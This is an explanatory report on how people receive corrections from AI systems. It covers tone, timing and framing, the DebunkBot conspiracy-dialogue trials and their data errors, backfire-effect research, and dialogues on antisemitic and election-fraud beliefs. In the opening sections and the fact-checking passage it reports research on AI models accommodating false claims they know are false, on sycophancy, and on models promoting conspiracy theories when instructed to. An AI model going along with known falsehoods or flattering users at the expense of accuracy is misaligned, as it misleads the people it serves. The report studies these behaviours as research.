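# How people receive corrections from AI systems: tone, timing and framing

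## What counts as a correction and what can follow from it

In this report, a correction is a statement by an AI system that something the user believes, assumes or has asked for is mistaken. For example, an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude might tell a user that a belief is false, or that the calculation they asked for cannot give the answer they want. The assistant could also go along with the mistake. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have studied whether people who are corrected change their minds, get annoyed or produce better work as a result.

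Many user mistakes reach an assistant as unstated assumptions. A mistaken assumption inside a question or an instruction is called a false premise. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter, who asks Mary how old the king of France is, taking for granted that France has a king. Mary can reject the premise by telling him there is no king, or she can answer "65" and let it stand, which linguists call accommodating it. Accommodating it leaves Peter worse off than before he asked, because Mary now seems to believe that France has a king too.

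AI models often accommodate false claims that they evidently have the knowledge to correct, especially when there is a job to do. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight language models (the software behind such assistants) 300 false claims, first on their own and then inside ordinary work requests. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims on their own and 10% inside a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. The test was hard because each claim came in up to ten different requests, and the requests discouraged unsolicited comments, so part of the drop is instruction-following. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

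A model's pushback rate is the share of mistaken user messages it objects to. The rate describes the model's behavior and doesn't measure how users react to the objections.

Chen and colleagues distinguish their finding from sycophancy because the trigger is the task, not the user's opinion. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) points out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also excludes warmth or politeness on its own.

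### An example with two shops

Suppose a user runs two online shops and wants their average conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy something). Shop A sold to 10 of its 100 visitors (10%) and shop B to 90 of its 300 (30%). The user tells the assistant to average the two percentages and expects 20%.

But shop B had three times as many visitors, so its rate should weigh three times as much: (1 × 10% + 3 × 30%) / 4 = 25%. Counting buyers directly gives the same answer, 100 out of 400 visitors. The user wrongly assumed that averaging two rates gives the overall rate, which is safe only when the shops have equally many visitors or the same rate. If the shops expect 4,000 visitors next year in the same mix, this mistake will lead the user to plan for 800 sales instead of 1,000.

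The 20% figure would be right if the user wanted the average of the shops' rates, with each shop counted once. An assistant that "corrected" that user would be making a mistaken correction, meaning one that contradicts a user who was right or replaces one error with another. From here on, the user wants the overall rate, so 20% is wrong.

An assistant that objects has to choose its wording. Here are three versions:

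- Blunt: "No, 20% is wrong. Shop B had more visitors, so the overall rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%."
- Softened: "Averaging the two percentages is an easy step to take. Shop B had more visitors, though, so the overall rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%."
- Hedged: "20% might not be quite right. Shop B seems to have had more visitors, so the overall rate may be closer to 100 out of 400, or 25%."

People often confuse softening with hedging. Softening changes how the remark treats the person without weakening the claim, while hedging weakens the claim itself. The hedge in this example is also inaccurate, because the result of dividing 100 by 400 is certain. On a contested medical question, a hedge might be the only honest wording.

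Corrections also differ in timing. The assistant can object before doing the task: "Averaging the percentages won't give you the overall rate, because shop B had more visitors. Shall I pool the visitors instead?" It can object during the task, at the step where the mistake would enter: "Shop A's rate is 10% and shop B's is 30%. I've pooled the visitors for the overall rate, because a plain average would undercount shop B. The overall rate is 25%." Or it can do as the user asked and object afterward: "The average of 10% and 30% is 20%. This isn't the overall rate, which is 100 out of 400, or 25%." The first approach adds an exchange. The last shows the wrong number first, and a hurried user may copy it and stop reading.

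The remaining choice is whether to offer an alternative. "20% isn't the overall rate" is a complete correction, but it leaves the user without a figure to put in the report. Every other version above gives the right figure, or at least a way to get it.

These choices combine freely. Three wordings, three placements, and an alternative or none make eighteen possible replies to one small sum. A study that compares two replies therefore has to hold everything else still, or nobody can tell which difference did the work. (That is why the blunt, softened and hedged versions all give the same reason and the same number.)

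### From the reply to the user's next move

For a correction to do lasting good, the user has to notice it, understand it, believe it, act on it and remember it. This list shortens a model by the psychologist William McGuire. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* sorts McGuire's steps into two stages, reception (from exposure and attention to comprehension) and yielding (attitude change, memory, decision and action). McGuire puts memory before action, but this list puts it last because researchers check it last.

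The user with two shops can drop out at any step. They may paste the 20% into a slide without reading the note underneath. They may read the note and not see why the number of visitors matters, or see why and still trust their own method. They may be convinced but leave the slide alone because their boss has already quoted 20%. Or they may fix the slide, then average the percentages again next month. In McGuire's model, some of the audience is lost at every stage. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* used this feature to keep expectations modest for a US campaign to get children exercising. If nine in ten users made it through each of the five steps, fewer than six in ten would reach the end (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

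In this report, belief change is the difference in a person's stated belief before and after the correction, compared with a control group. Follow-through is what the person then does, such as revising the work or changing a decision. Durability is how much of the belief change remains when researchers ask again days or months later.

The order of these steps is looser than the list suggests. A user can act without believing, for instance by leaving the assistant's 25% in the table because changing it back is a bother. Feelings don't always follow the steps either. A user can accept a correction, resent it or ignore it, and a user who resents it can still act on it. So a satisfaction rating, the thumbs-up or score a user gives a reply on the spot, can be low for a correction that worked and high for a reply that left the error on the slide.

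### Two reasons to expect resistance

According to politeness theory, being contradicted is itself the problem. Brown and Levinson (1978) built the theory in *Universals in language usage* from close study of Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English. Its central idea, taken from the sociologist Erving Goffman, is face, the public self-image that people want others to accept. Dimitrova-Galaczi explains in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that face covers two wants: to have other people's approval (positive face) and to go about one's business unimpeded (negative face). A remark that endangers either is a face threat. "20% is wrong" threatens positive face because it makes the user look careless, while "Redo the slide" threatens negative face.

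Lachenmaier and colleagues list the usual ways people avoid such threats to face, which include hedging, using words like "might" and leaving the remark out. The theory predicts that a softened correction will be received better than a blunt one, and it explains why a polite speaker may never make the correction. It is less clear how far the theory holds across cultures. Dimitrova-Galaczi notes that some linguists attribute politeness in non-Western societies more to social convention than to strategies for protecting face.

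Reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, describes how people respond when something threatens their belief that they are free to do or think something. According to *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), the threat arouses reactance, which is anger together with an urge to resist, and the person tries to get the freedom back, sometimes by doing what the message warned against. The paper gives the example of underage college students who drank more after the legal drinking age went up. People can defend their freedom to hold an opinion in the same way as their freedom to act, according to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*. The corresponding fear about corrections is the backfire effect, where a correction leaves people more convinced of the false belief.

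Researchers measure reactance with questionnaires. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, participants rated statements about threat ("The message tried to pressure me") and anger ("This message makes me feel irritated"), and reported how negative their thoughts had been. Rosenberg and colleagues review some practical findings from such studies. "Must" and "should" arouse more reactance than "perhaps" and "maybe". Messages about preventing cancer aroused less reactance when they offered two options (sunscreen or protective clothing) than when they offered one. Ending with a reminder that the choice is the reader's own often helps, though it can have no effect, or even do harm, when the message is already gentle.

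The two theories recommend different repairs. If the correction threatens the user's face, the assistant should spare them embarrassment, for example by granting that averaging the percentages is an easy step to take. If it threatens their freedom, a compliment won't help much, and the assistant should give both the pooled rate and the plain average and let the user choose whichever suits the report. A correction about shop visitors probably threatens face more than freedom, but wording it as "You must never average percentages" threatens both.

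Neither theory was developed with machines in mind, and it's unclear whether people lose face in front of software. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite evidence that people use face-saving language with robots, but this shows people sparing the robot, not being embarrassed by it. The evidence for reactance is more direct. *Don't touch that dial* tested messages from a smart thermostat that changed the temperature setting, and their wording accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in how much people felt their freedom was threatened and 8% of the variation in anger. The thermostat also provoked more anger when it gave no reason for the change. But it took something away from the user by changing the temperature, unlike an assistant that disputes an average.

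### Putting a number on belief

Researchers need a measure of belief that detects small changes to tell whether a correction changed anyone's mind. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. An AI model condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then had a debunking dialogue, a conversation in which the AI is instructed to argue against a person's false belief. After three rounds, the participant rated the same statement again.

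The difference between the two ratings can overstate the effect of the correction, because these trials admit only people who start at 50 or above. Suppose someone would say 70 on most days but happens to say 85 on the day of the study. Asked again, they will probably answer closer to 70, even if the correction had no effect. People who happened to rate their belief unusually low that day may have missed the cutoff, so fewer of them are in the trial to drift upward. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To account for it, researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that has a conversation about something else, then subtract that group's change from the change in the corrected group.

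In a later experiment, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats versus dogs. Average belief fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, in the group that had the debunking dialogue, so the debunking accounts for about 13 points of the fall. The average participant in the second group was less sure than before but still on the "true" side of the scale. A fall of 14.6 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way.

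Even with a chat about cats as the control, someone who has just spent several minutes hearing an AI argue against their belief may rate it lower to be agreeable, or because the arguments are still fresh. Asking again later helps show whether the change lasts. In the 2024 trial, Costello and colleagues followed up with participants after 10 days and again after two months. Some people drop out before a follow-up, and those who felt the dialogue had wasted their time may be the most likely to do so. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, so the researchers reran the analysis as if all of them had returned to their original belief.

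## AI dialogues that lowered conspiracy beliefs

The 2024 trial by Costello and colleagues, published in *Science*, was the first strong evidence that an AI system can talk people out of conspiracy theories they already believe. Many psychologists had expected facts to be of little use, because they thought people believe conspiracy theories to meet needs, such as feeling safe or in control, that facts don't remove. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that standard rebuttals leave much of a believer's evidence unanswered, since committed believers often know a lot about their theory and may believe the same theory for different reasons. A language model can reply to whatever evidence the person brings.

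The trial used GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models available in early 2024, though newer ones have long since overtaken it. The researchers paid American adults to take part in two studies through an online survey platform. After errors in the data came to light in 2026, they corrected the sample sizes to 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2.

### How the trial worked

Suppose a participant in Study 1 believes that more than one gunman shot President Kennedy. (Theories about Kennedy's death were the most common kind in the trial.) The participant first rates 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a film studio staged the moon landings. They then describe their own theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed not to call the theory a conspiracy theory or judge it, condenses this description into a statement, which the participant rates 80 out of 100.

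The analysis excluded people who rated their statement below 50, named no real conspiracy theory, or said the AI had summarized them wrongly. Everyone else was randomly assigned a conversation topic.

Six in ten participants got the debunking dialogue. The model received each participant's description, evidence and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to stop believing the theory. The three rounds took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's messages were often hundreds of words long. The researchers told participants they were talking to an AI.

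The model seems to have been polite even though its instructions asked for simple language but not politeness. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) tried the public version of the chatbot, DebunkBot, which opened its messages by praising his openness and candor. He found this "a little too faux-friendly" and suspected, without much confidence, that the people researchers most want to reach would find it patronizing.

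The other four in ten participants formed the control group and talked with the AI about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. In the conversations about cats and dogs, the AI had instructions to argue against the participant's preference, so these participants also spent several minutes with an AI that disagreed with them. Their results didn't differ significantly from those of the other control participants. So disagreement with an AI doesn't seem to lower conspiracy belief by itself, at least when the disagreement is about pets.

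But nobody in the control group heard that their theory was false. The trial therefore compares a long, tailored rebuttal with no rebuttal, and it can't say whether one blunt sentence would have done as well. (A bare statement did do worse than a dialogue in later trials on election fraud claims, which Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, report.)

Study 2 followed nearly the same steps but dropped the opening list of 15 theories, which might have influenced participants' answers. It also blocked pasting so that participants couldn't have a chatbot write their answers.

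### A 20% fall is not a fall of 20 points

In the original analysis, belief fell 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group in Study 1, and 12.3 points more in Study 2. News coverage usually reported the result as a 20% reduction, which is easy to misread.

For the participant who started at 80, a 20% fall is 16 points, which leaves them at 64. A fall of 20 percentage points would leave them at 60. The gap is larger for people who start lower. Someone at 50 would end at 40 after a 20% fall and at 30 after a fall of 20 percentage points.

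The 20% figure is the fall in the debunking group, without subtracting the change in the control group. In Study 1, belief fell by about 21% in the debunking group and 1% in the control group, and in Study 2 it fell by 19% and 3%. Participants in Study 2 started at about 81 on average, so the 12.3-point drop attributable to the dialogue was roughly 15% of their starting belief.

In Study 1, 27.4% of the debunking group ended with a belief rating below the midpoint of 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. This is the closest figure to the share of believers who gave up their theory, which the 20% does not measure. MIT Sloan's press release *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) said that about 1 in 4 participants "disavowed" their theory. That is too strong, because someone who finished at 45 would be counted despite hardly having disavowed it.

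Researchers often compare studies by dividing the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. By this measure the effect was 1.15 in Study 1 and 0.79 in Study 2. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of 0.16. This comparison exaggerates the dialogues' advantage. The trial admitted only people at 50 or above, so their starting answers were bunched together, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, and dividing 16.8 points by such a small spread gives a large effect. Many of the earlier studies also tested people who had never believed the theory and so had less belief to lose. The dialogues probably did work better than earlier methods, but these numbers don't establish that they worked seven times better.

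The effect was smaller for people who cared most about their theory. Among those who rated it most important to their worldview, belief fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to 11 points. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told the science magazine Nautilus that some beliefs tie people to their community, which would explain why they are hard to shift with evidence alone. People who trusted AI more also changed their minds more, although the estimated drop was still around 10 points for those with minimal trust.

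### Other theories, intentions and true claims

Belief also fell in theories that the AI hadn't discussed. In Study 1, average belief in the 15 theories on the opening list, excluding any that matched the participant's own, fell by about 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. For theories the participant had rated above 50 at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean, and subtracting it leaves a drop of about 6 points.

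The evidence about behavior is weaker because participants only said what they would do. In Study 2, the dialogue made them more willing to unfollow or ignore social media accounts that promote their theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Both shifts were about 0.4 standard deviations. Willingness to join a protest in support of the theory fell slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance, and few participants had wanted to protest in the first place.

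In part of Study 2, Costello and colleagues tried to measure action by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking the participant to sign it. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory. For example, one participant who thought the government was hiding aliens got a petition for more government transparency about aliens. The researchers had other people rate 404 of the petitions, and only about half were judged by a majority to oppose the theory. The researchers therefore discarded the measure, which left the trial with no usable evidence of whether participants acted on any change in belief.

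The AI's arguments were mostly accurate in the sample that was checked. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from conversations covering each of the 11 main kinds of theory, rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias. Even if those claims were a random sample, finding no false ones would still be compatible with about 2% of all the AI's claims being false, and the trial included well over a thousand debunking conversations. Checking individual claims also can't detect an argument that misleads by leaving things out. Accuracy matters because AI dialogues can also strengthen conspiracy beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could do this when instructed to argue for conspiracy theories.

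A few participants had named conspiracies that were real, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but they made up about 1% of Study 2, or fewer than 20 people, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The result is very weak evidence of what happens when an AI tries to correct someone who is right.

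### The errors in the data

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, warning readers that it was looking into a problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* gives two reasons. The screening rules in the manuscript didn't match those in the published analysis code, and a code-merging error had added spliced rows that didn't belong in the public dataset. Some of the confusion is visible in the authors' manuscript, where the abstract gives 2,190 participants but the final samples in the methods section, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327.

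On September 29, 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected data to their study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The two corrected samples contain 2,094 people, and the primary analyses use only the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The corrected analysis of protest intentions uses only Study 2b, the second of Study 2's two survey waves, because the question in the first wave didn't say whether the protest would be for or against the theory.

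The archive's summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20%. The authors told *Science* that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. This is easy to believe for the screening problem. Participants answered the screening questions before they were randomly assigned to groups, so a loose rule should have let the wrong people into both groups at similar rates. The problem therefore affects whom the result describes more than whether the dialogue worked. The effect of the spliced rows is harder to judge from outside.

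The 16.8- and 12.3-point estimates are the original ones, and the corrected estimates may differ a little. *Science* doesn't appear to have published a formal correction as of early December 2026, although the authors have prepared corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials.

Repeating the experiment is a better test than rechecking the old data, and several groups have repeated it. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who had no part in the trial, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The Retraction Watch article, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, gives no sample sizes or effects for these experiments, so his statement is weaker evidence than a published trial. In one such trial, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate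 team in the Netherlands and Germany found that chatbots lowered belief in conspiracy theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026).

Other replications share authors with the original study. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found the effect again in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, and Costello and colleagues found it in the later experiment that varied the dialogue in eight ways. Researchers have also tried the method on antisemitic theories, in a study the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) published, and on theories only days old, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. With these replications, the basic finding no longer depends on the 2024 dataset.

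### How well the effect lasted

The evidence that the change lasts comes from Study 1, because Study 2 had no follow-ups. Among the Study 1 participants who came back, belief in the debunking group had changed by only an estimated 0.03 points two months after the conversation, and the margin of error rules out a rebound of more than about 2.3 points.

About 16% of participants didn't return for the follow-up after 10 days and 32% didn't return after two months, with almost equal shares missing from the debunking and control groups. Those who left had initially believed their theory about as strongly as those who stayed. This is only partly reassuring, because comparing starting beliefs can't show whether people who disliked the dialogue were more likely to leave.

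The reanalysis that assumed missing participants had reverted to their original belief still found an effect of 12.7 points, but it applied that assumption to only 14% of participants, fewer than had dropped out at either follow-up. If the 32% missing at two months had all reverted, about 11 points would remain (16.8 × 0.68 ≈ 11.4). Even on this harsh assumption, most of the change lasted two months.

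Another possible problem is that people who rated their belief "60" after the conversation may remember that answer and repeat it later to be consistent, whatever they think by then. The control group doesn't solve this, because its members can also remember their own, higher answers. The results for the other theories help somewhat, since few people will remember 15 separate ratings for two months. After two months, the debunking group's belief in the other theories they had initially believed was still about 5 points lower than the control group's.

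### Paid volunteers and everyone else

The participants had agreed to take part in a study and earned money by finishing it. They wrote out their belief and their reasons before the AI disagreed with them. A writing test screened out people who gave careless or incoherent answers, and Study 2 also excluded people using a phone. Few participants quit partway (1.8% in Study 1 and 3.7% in Study 2).

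The trial is therefore a good test of whether people believe a correction they have read, but it reveals little about whether they would choose to read one. Someone who asks an assistant to write a toast with a joke about the faked moon landing hasn't set aside eight minutes to discuss the landing, and can skip the correction or close the window. Costello and colleagues suggest that search engines could answer conspiracy-related searches with tailored AI summaries, and that AI accounts could reply to people who share conspiracy theories online. The trial didn't test unrequested corrections like these. The researchers also doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

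The researchers repeated the test on a survey platform whose users pay less attention and take fewer academic surveys. Of the 901 people who entered, only 211 passed the attention checks, and 101 of those believed a conspiracy theory. Their average belief fell by 11 points, from about 88. There was no control group, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean, and the result covers only the minority who passed the attention checks.

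Unpaid visitors to DebunkBot behaved differently from paid participants. The researchers put it on a public website, which had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months. According to Dollman, the vast majority left without finishing a conversation, and about a third of those who finished withheld their data. Those who finished and shared their data differed from typical conspiracy believers in that most leaned Democratic, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at a high school diploma. They had also, in effect, asked for a correction by choosing to visit a site that invited them to test their beliefs against an AI.

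Among these visitors, 61% were less certain of their theory afterward, 23% were as certain as before and 17% were more certain. Some of the 17% may have become more certain because the AI argued with them. But Dollman's figures include people who didn't believe their theory to begin with, and anyone who started at 0 could only stay there or go up. Others were probably joking (the site attracted a number of people who said that birds aren't real). Without a control group, it is impossible to tell how many of the 17% became more certain because of the dialogue.

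## The backfire effect and political beliefs

Some people became more certain of their conspiracy theory after talking to DebunkBot. This fits the popular idea that correcting a political belief tied to someone's identity makes them hold it more firmly. If that happened often, an assistant might do less harm by ignoring a political falsehood than by correcting it.

The proposed mechanism is plausible. People who hear an unwelcome fact think of counterarguments, and those who argue back vigorously enough may end up with more reasons for their belief in mind than before. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) called this outcome a backfire effect and reported the experiment that made it famous.

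### The experiment on Iraq's weapons

In fall 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. The speech defended the Iraq war in words that could suggest Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction to pass to terrorists. For some students, the article also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of these weapons and no active program to make them. All the students then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed the weapons and that Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion.

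Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

The experiment behind the 64% figure included only 33 conservatives. If about half of them read each version, roughly five people agreed in one group and ten or eleven in the other.

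Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in spring 2006 with new students, a simpler article and a simpler question. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons, rather than more. Nyhan and Reifler suggested several possible reasons, including that the Bush administration had stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war and that the new wording left less room for argument. However, they found a second backfire, on the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue. Agreement among conservatives was 36% without the correction and 67% with it, but this group was also small (60 people). Corrections of two beliefs more common on the left, about stem cell research and the war in Afghanistan, didn't backfire.

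Corrections backfired in two of five experiments. In a later review, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complained that people had taken the 2010 paper to show that all corrections are counterproductive, which it never claimed. ABC News, for example, told its audience that people ignore facts that contradict their beliefs or twist them to fit.

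### The search for more backfires

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) report five experiments in which they showed more than 10,100 people misleading statements by American politicians, with or without a correction. They chose 52 issues on which a backfire seemed likely, but none of the corrections backfired. In an early draft, which covered 36 of the issues, they had found one backfire, again on Iraq's weapons. The backfire disappeared when they worded the correction more simply, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016).

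Corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Ideology affected how far people's beliefs moved on most issues, but it didn't move them away from the correction.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, Guess and Coppock (2018) also found no backlash in three large survey experiments, even under conditions that should have favored it. One of the experiments used a nationally representative sample.

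Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter on *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, which tested fact-checks of Donald Trump during the 2016 presidential campaign, when his supporters had strong reason to resist them. In one experiment, people read an article about his convention speech, which had described an America overrun by crime. Some versions added official figures showing that violent crime had fallen sharply since the early 1990s, and some of those also quoted Trump's campaign chairman dismissing the figures. In the other experiment, people were encouraged to watch a presidential debate and saw a fact-check of one of Trump's claims about jobs the same night. Both fact-checks made his supporters' beliefs more accurate, even when the article included the chairman's dismissal.

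Researchers have proposed a second cause of backfire, unrelated to identity. Denying a myth usually means repeating it, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar. A leaflet saying that a vaccine does not alter your DNA might therefore leave some readers with a vague memory linking vaccines and altered DNA. In *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson tried to reproduce a 2017 finding of this kind and could not.

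### How unsteady answers imitate a backfire

Random variation in people's answers can also look like a backfire effect. Suppose each participant's real belief in a claim is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but they are equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7. If a researcher asks them twice without correcting them in between, there is a one in three chance that a participant's second answer will be at least two points higher than the first. Now suppose a correction lowers everyone's real belief to 3, so that they answer 1, 3 or 5 the second time. One participant in nine will still give a higher answer than before (a 3 followed by a 5). A researcher who counted these participants would report that the correction had backfired for 11% of them, even though it had lowered everyone's belief.

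In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) had people rate their belief in 21 false claims, on subjects ranging from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether the British spread Marmite contains meat. They corrected the claims for one group only, then asked everyone again three weeks later. In the first of their two experiments, with 388 people, belief in a claim rose by two or more points for an average of 13% of those who had read the correction and 24% of those who hadn't. Some of the rise in the uncorrected group probably came from familiarity, since that group's average belief went up slightly. But in neither experiment did belief in any claim rise significantly more often with a correction than without one.

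Swire-Thompson and colleagues also measured how consistent the answers to each claim were by comparing the uncorrected group's first and second ratings. The less consistent the answers, the more often a claim seemed to backfire, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. The claim's perceived importance made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, belief was most likely to rise for the claims people had believed least at the start. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, whereas people defending cherished beliefs should have produced the opposite.

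Among DebunkBot's visitors, 17% became more certain, which is less than the 24% who did so here without any correction. But the visitors gave their two answers minutes apart rather than three weeks apart, so their answers should have varied less.

Chance is a more likely explanation for the original Iraq result than regression to the mean, which can't explain it because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student about the weapons only once and compared the two groups. The study had so few conservatives that a small number of especially firm believers could have ended up in the group that read the correction. The experiment also relied on a single question, which usually gives less reliable results than several questions combined. In an earlier review of 31 studies, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that single questions made up half of the measures but 81% of the reported backfires.

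None of this proves that backfire never happens. The participants were mostly ordinary survey-takers, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues didn't seek out extreme believers such as followers of QAnon. But the studies that originally reported backfires used similar samples, so they don't cover extreme believers either.

### Why false beliefs survive corrections that work

Many false beliefs last for years, even if corrections usually work. In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that corrections reach too few of the people who need them and that their effects fade, while politicians and partisan media keep repeating the false claim. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. After Barack Obama released his full birth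 certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 that share had fallen back to its earlier level.

The clearest numbers on how the effect of corrections fades come from eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election campaign. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that 49% of the effect of a written fact-check remained after one week. The average estimate after more than two weeks is 34%, but it is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. These figures replace the incorrect 66% and 50% in the published article. Of the six corrections that the researchers followed for more than two weeks, one barely faded, and the other five no longer had a detectable effect.

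For an assistant, the fading of a correction's effect is a bigger practical problem than backfire. A user who accepts a correction but then hears the false claim from a favorite politician every day may believe it again within a week. The effect of the 2024 conspiracy dialogues hardly faded over two months, but few politicians were repeating theories about Kennedy's death during that time. Beliefs about current politics or an ethnic group are a harder test of whether corrections last.

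### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old, and prejudice gives people a motive to keep believing them. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested such theories in January 2025 on 1,224 American adults. Each had rated at least one of six theories above 50 out of 100, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Participants then described and rated their belief, as in the 2024 trial.

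Participants were then randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group had a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. A control group chatted with Claude about working from home. A third group had the same chat as the control group, then got a message that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

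The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group, about as much as in the 2024 trial, and by 9.3 points compared with the message alone. The message itself therefore seems to have lowered belief by about 4 points. This average shift toward the facts is striking because an AI that labels a person's belief dangerous and gives no reasons seems likely to cause backfire.

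The message also made it obvious what the researchers were hoping for. Rabb and colleagues therefore argue that the dialogue's larger effect can't come from participants telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The argument is good but not conclusive, since several rounds of argument may put more pressure on someone to concede than one message does.

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered the questions again. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the dialogue to 67.4 right after it, and was now 70.3, so 80% of the fall had lasted. But belief in the control group had also drifted down in the meantime, so part of that lasting fall would have happened without debunking. Rabb and colleagues prefer to measure how well each person's immediate change predicts their later change, and by that method they estimate that 49% of the fall lasted.

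That is close to the share of a written fact-check's effect that remained after only one week, so the effect of the dialogues may fade more slowly. The comparison is rough, though, because the researchers calculated the two figures differently and the fact-checks concerned recent campaign claims that were still in the news.

### Claims of election fraud

Before the 2024 US presidential election, *Dialogues on Democracy* tested AI dialogues about the belief that fraud decided the 2020 election, which Trump was still promoting. The participants were 1,802 Republicans, about 87% of whom had voted for him in 2020.

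In Study 1 of the trial, the AI either answered the participant's own claims about election fraud or, under instructions not to argue from evidence or reason, simply told them that the election wasn't rigged. Study 2 added a control group that debated an AI about cats and dogs.

The effects were much smaller than for older conspiracy theories. In Study 1, the tailored dialogue lowered belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.7 points compared with the bare statement, and it lowered confidence in the participant's own specific claim by 4.1 points. In Study 2, it lowered the same measures by 3.6 and 4.4 points compared with the pet debate.

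The dialogue's advantage over the bare statement is less secure than these figures suggest. The *Dialogues on Democracy* supplement also reports results for the sample that the researchers had committed in advance to analyze. In that sample, Study 2's bare statement lowered belief that fraud had changed the result by 3.3 points and the dialogue lowered it by 2.8, so the bare statement did at least as well on this question. Only the dialogue lowered people's confidence in their own claim, by 3.1 points. Perhaps a flat contradiction can slightly shift people's views on the general question without changing how they see the evidence they find convincing. The two conditions also used different models, GPT-4o for the bare statement and GPT-4 Turbo for the dialogue, which weakens the comparison.

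Either way, an AI flatly told Republicans that they were wrong about the 2020 election, and on average they didn't dig in.

Despite these small effects, beliefs about elections can change substantially. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that factual information raised Republicans' trust in elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and that the change lasted at least two weeks. By comparison, the 4.4-point fall in the dialogue trial is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the gap may come from differences in what the two studies measured.

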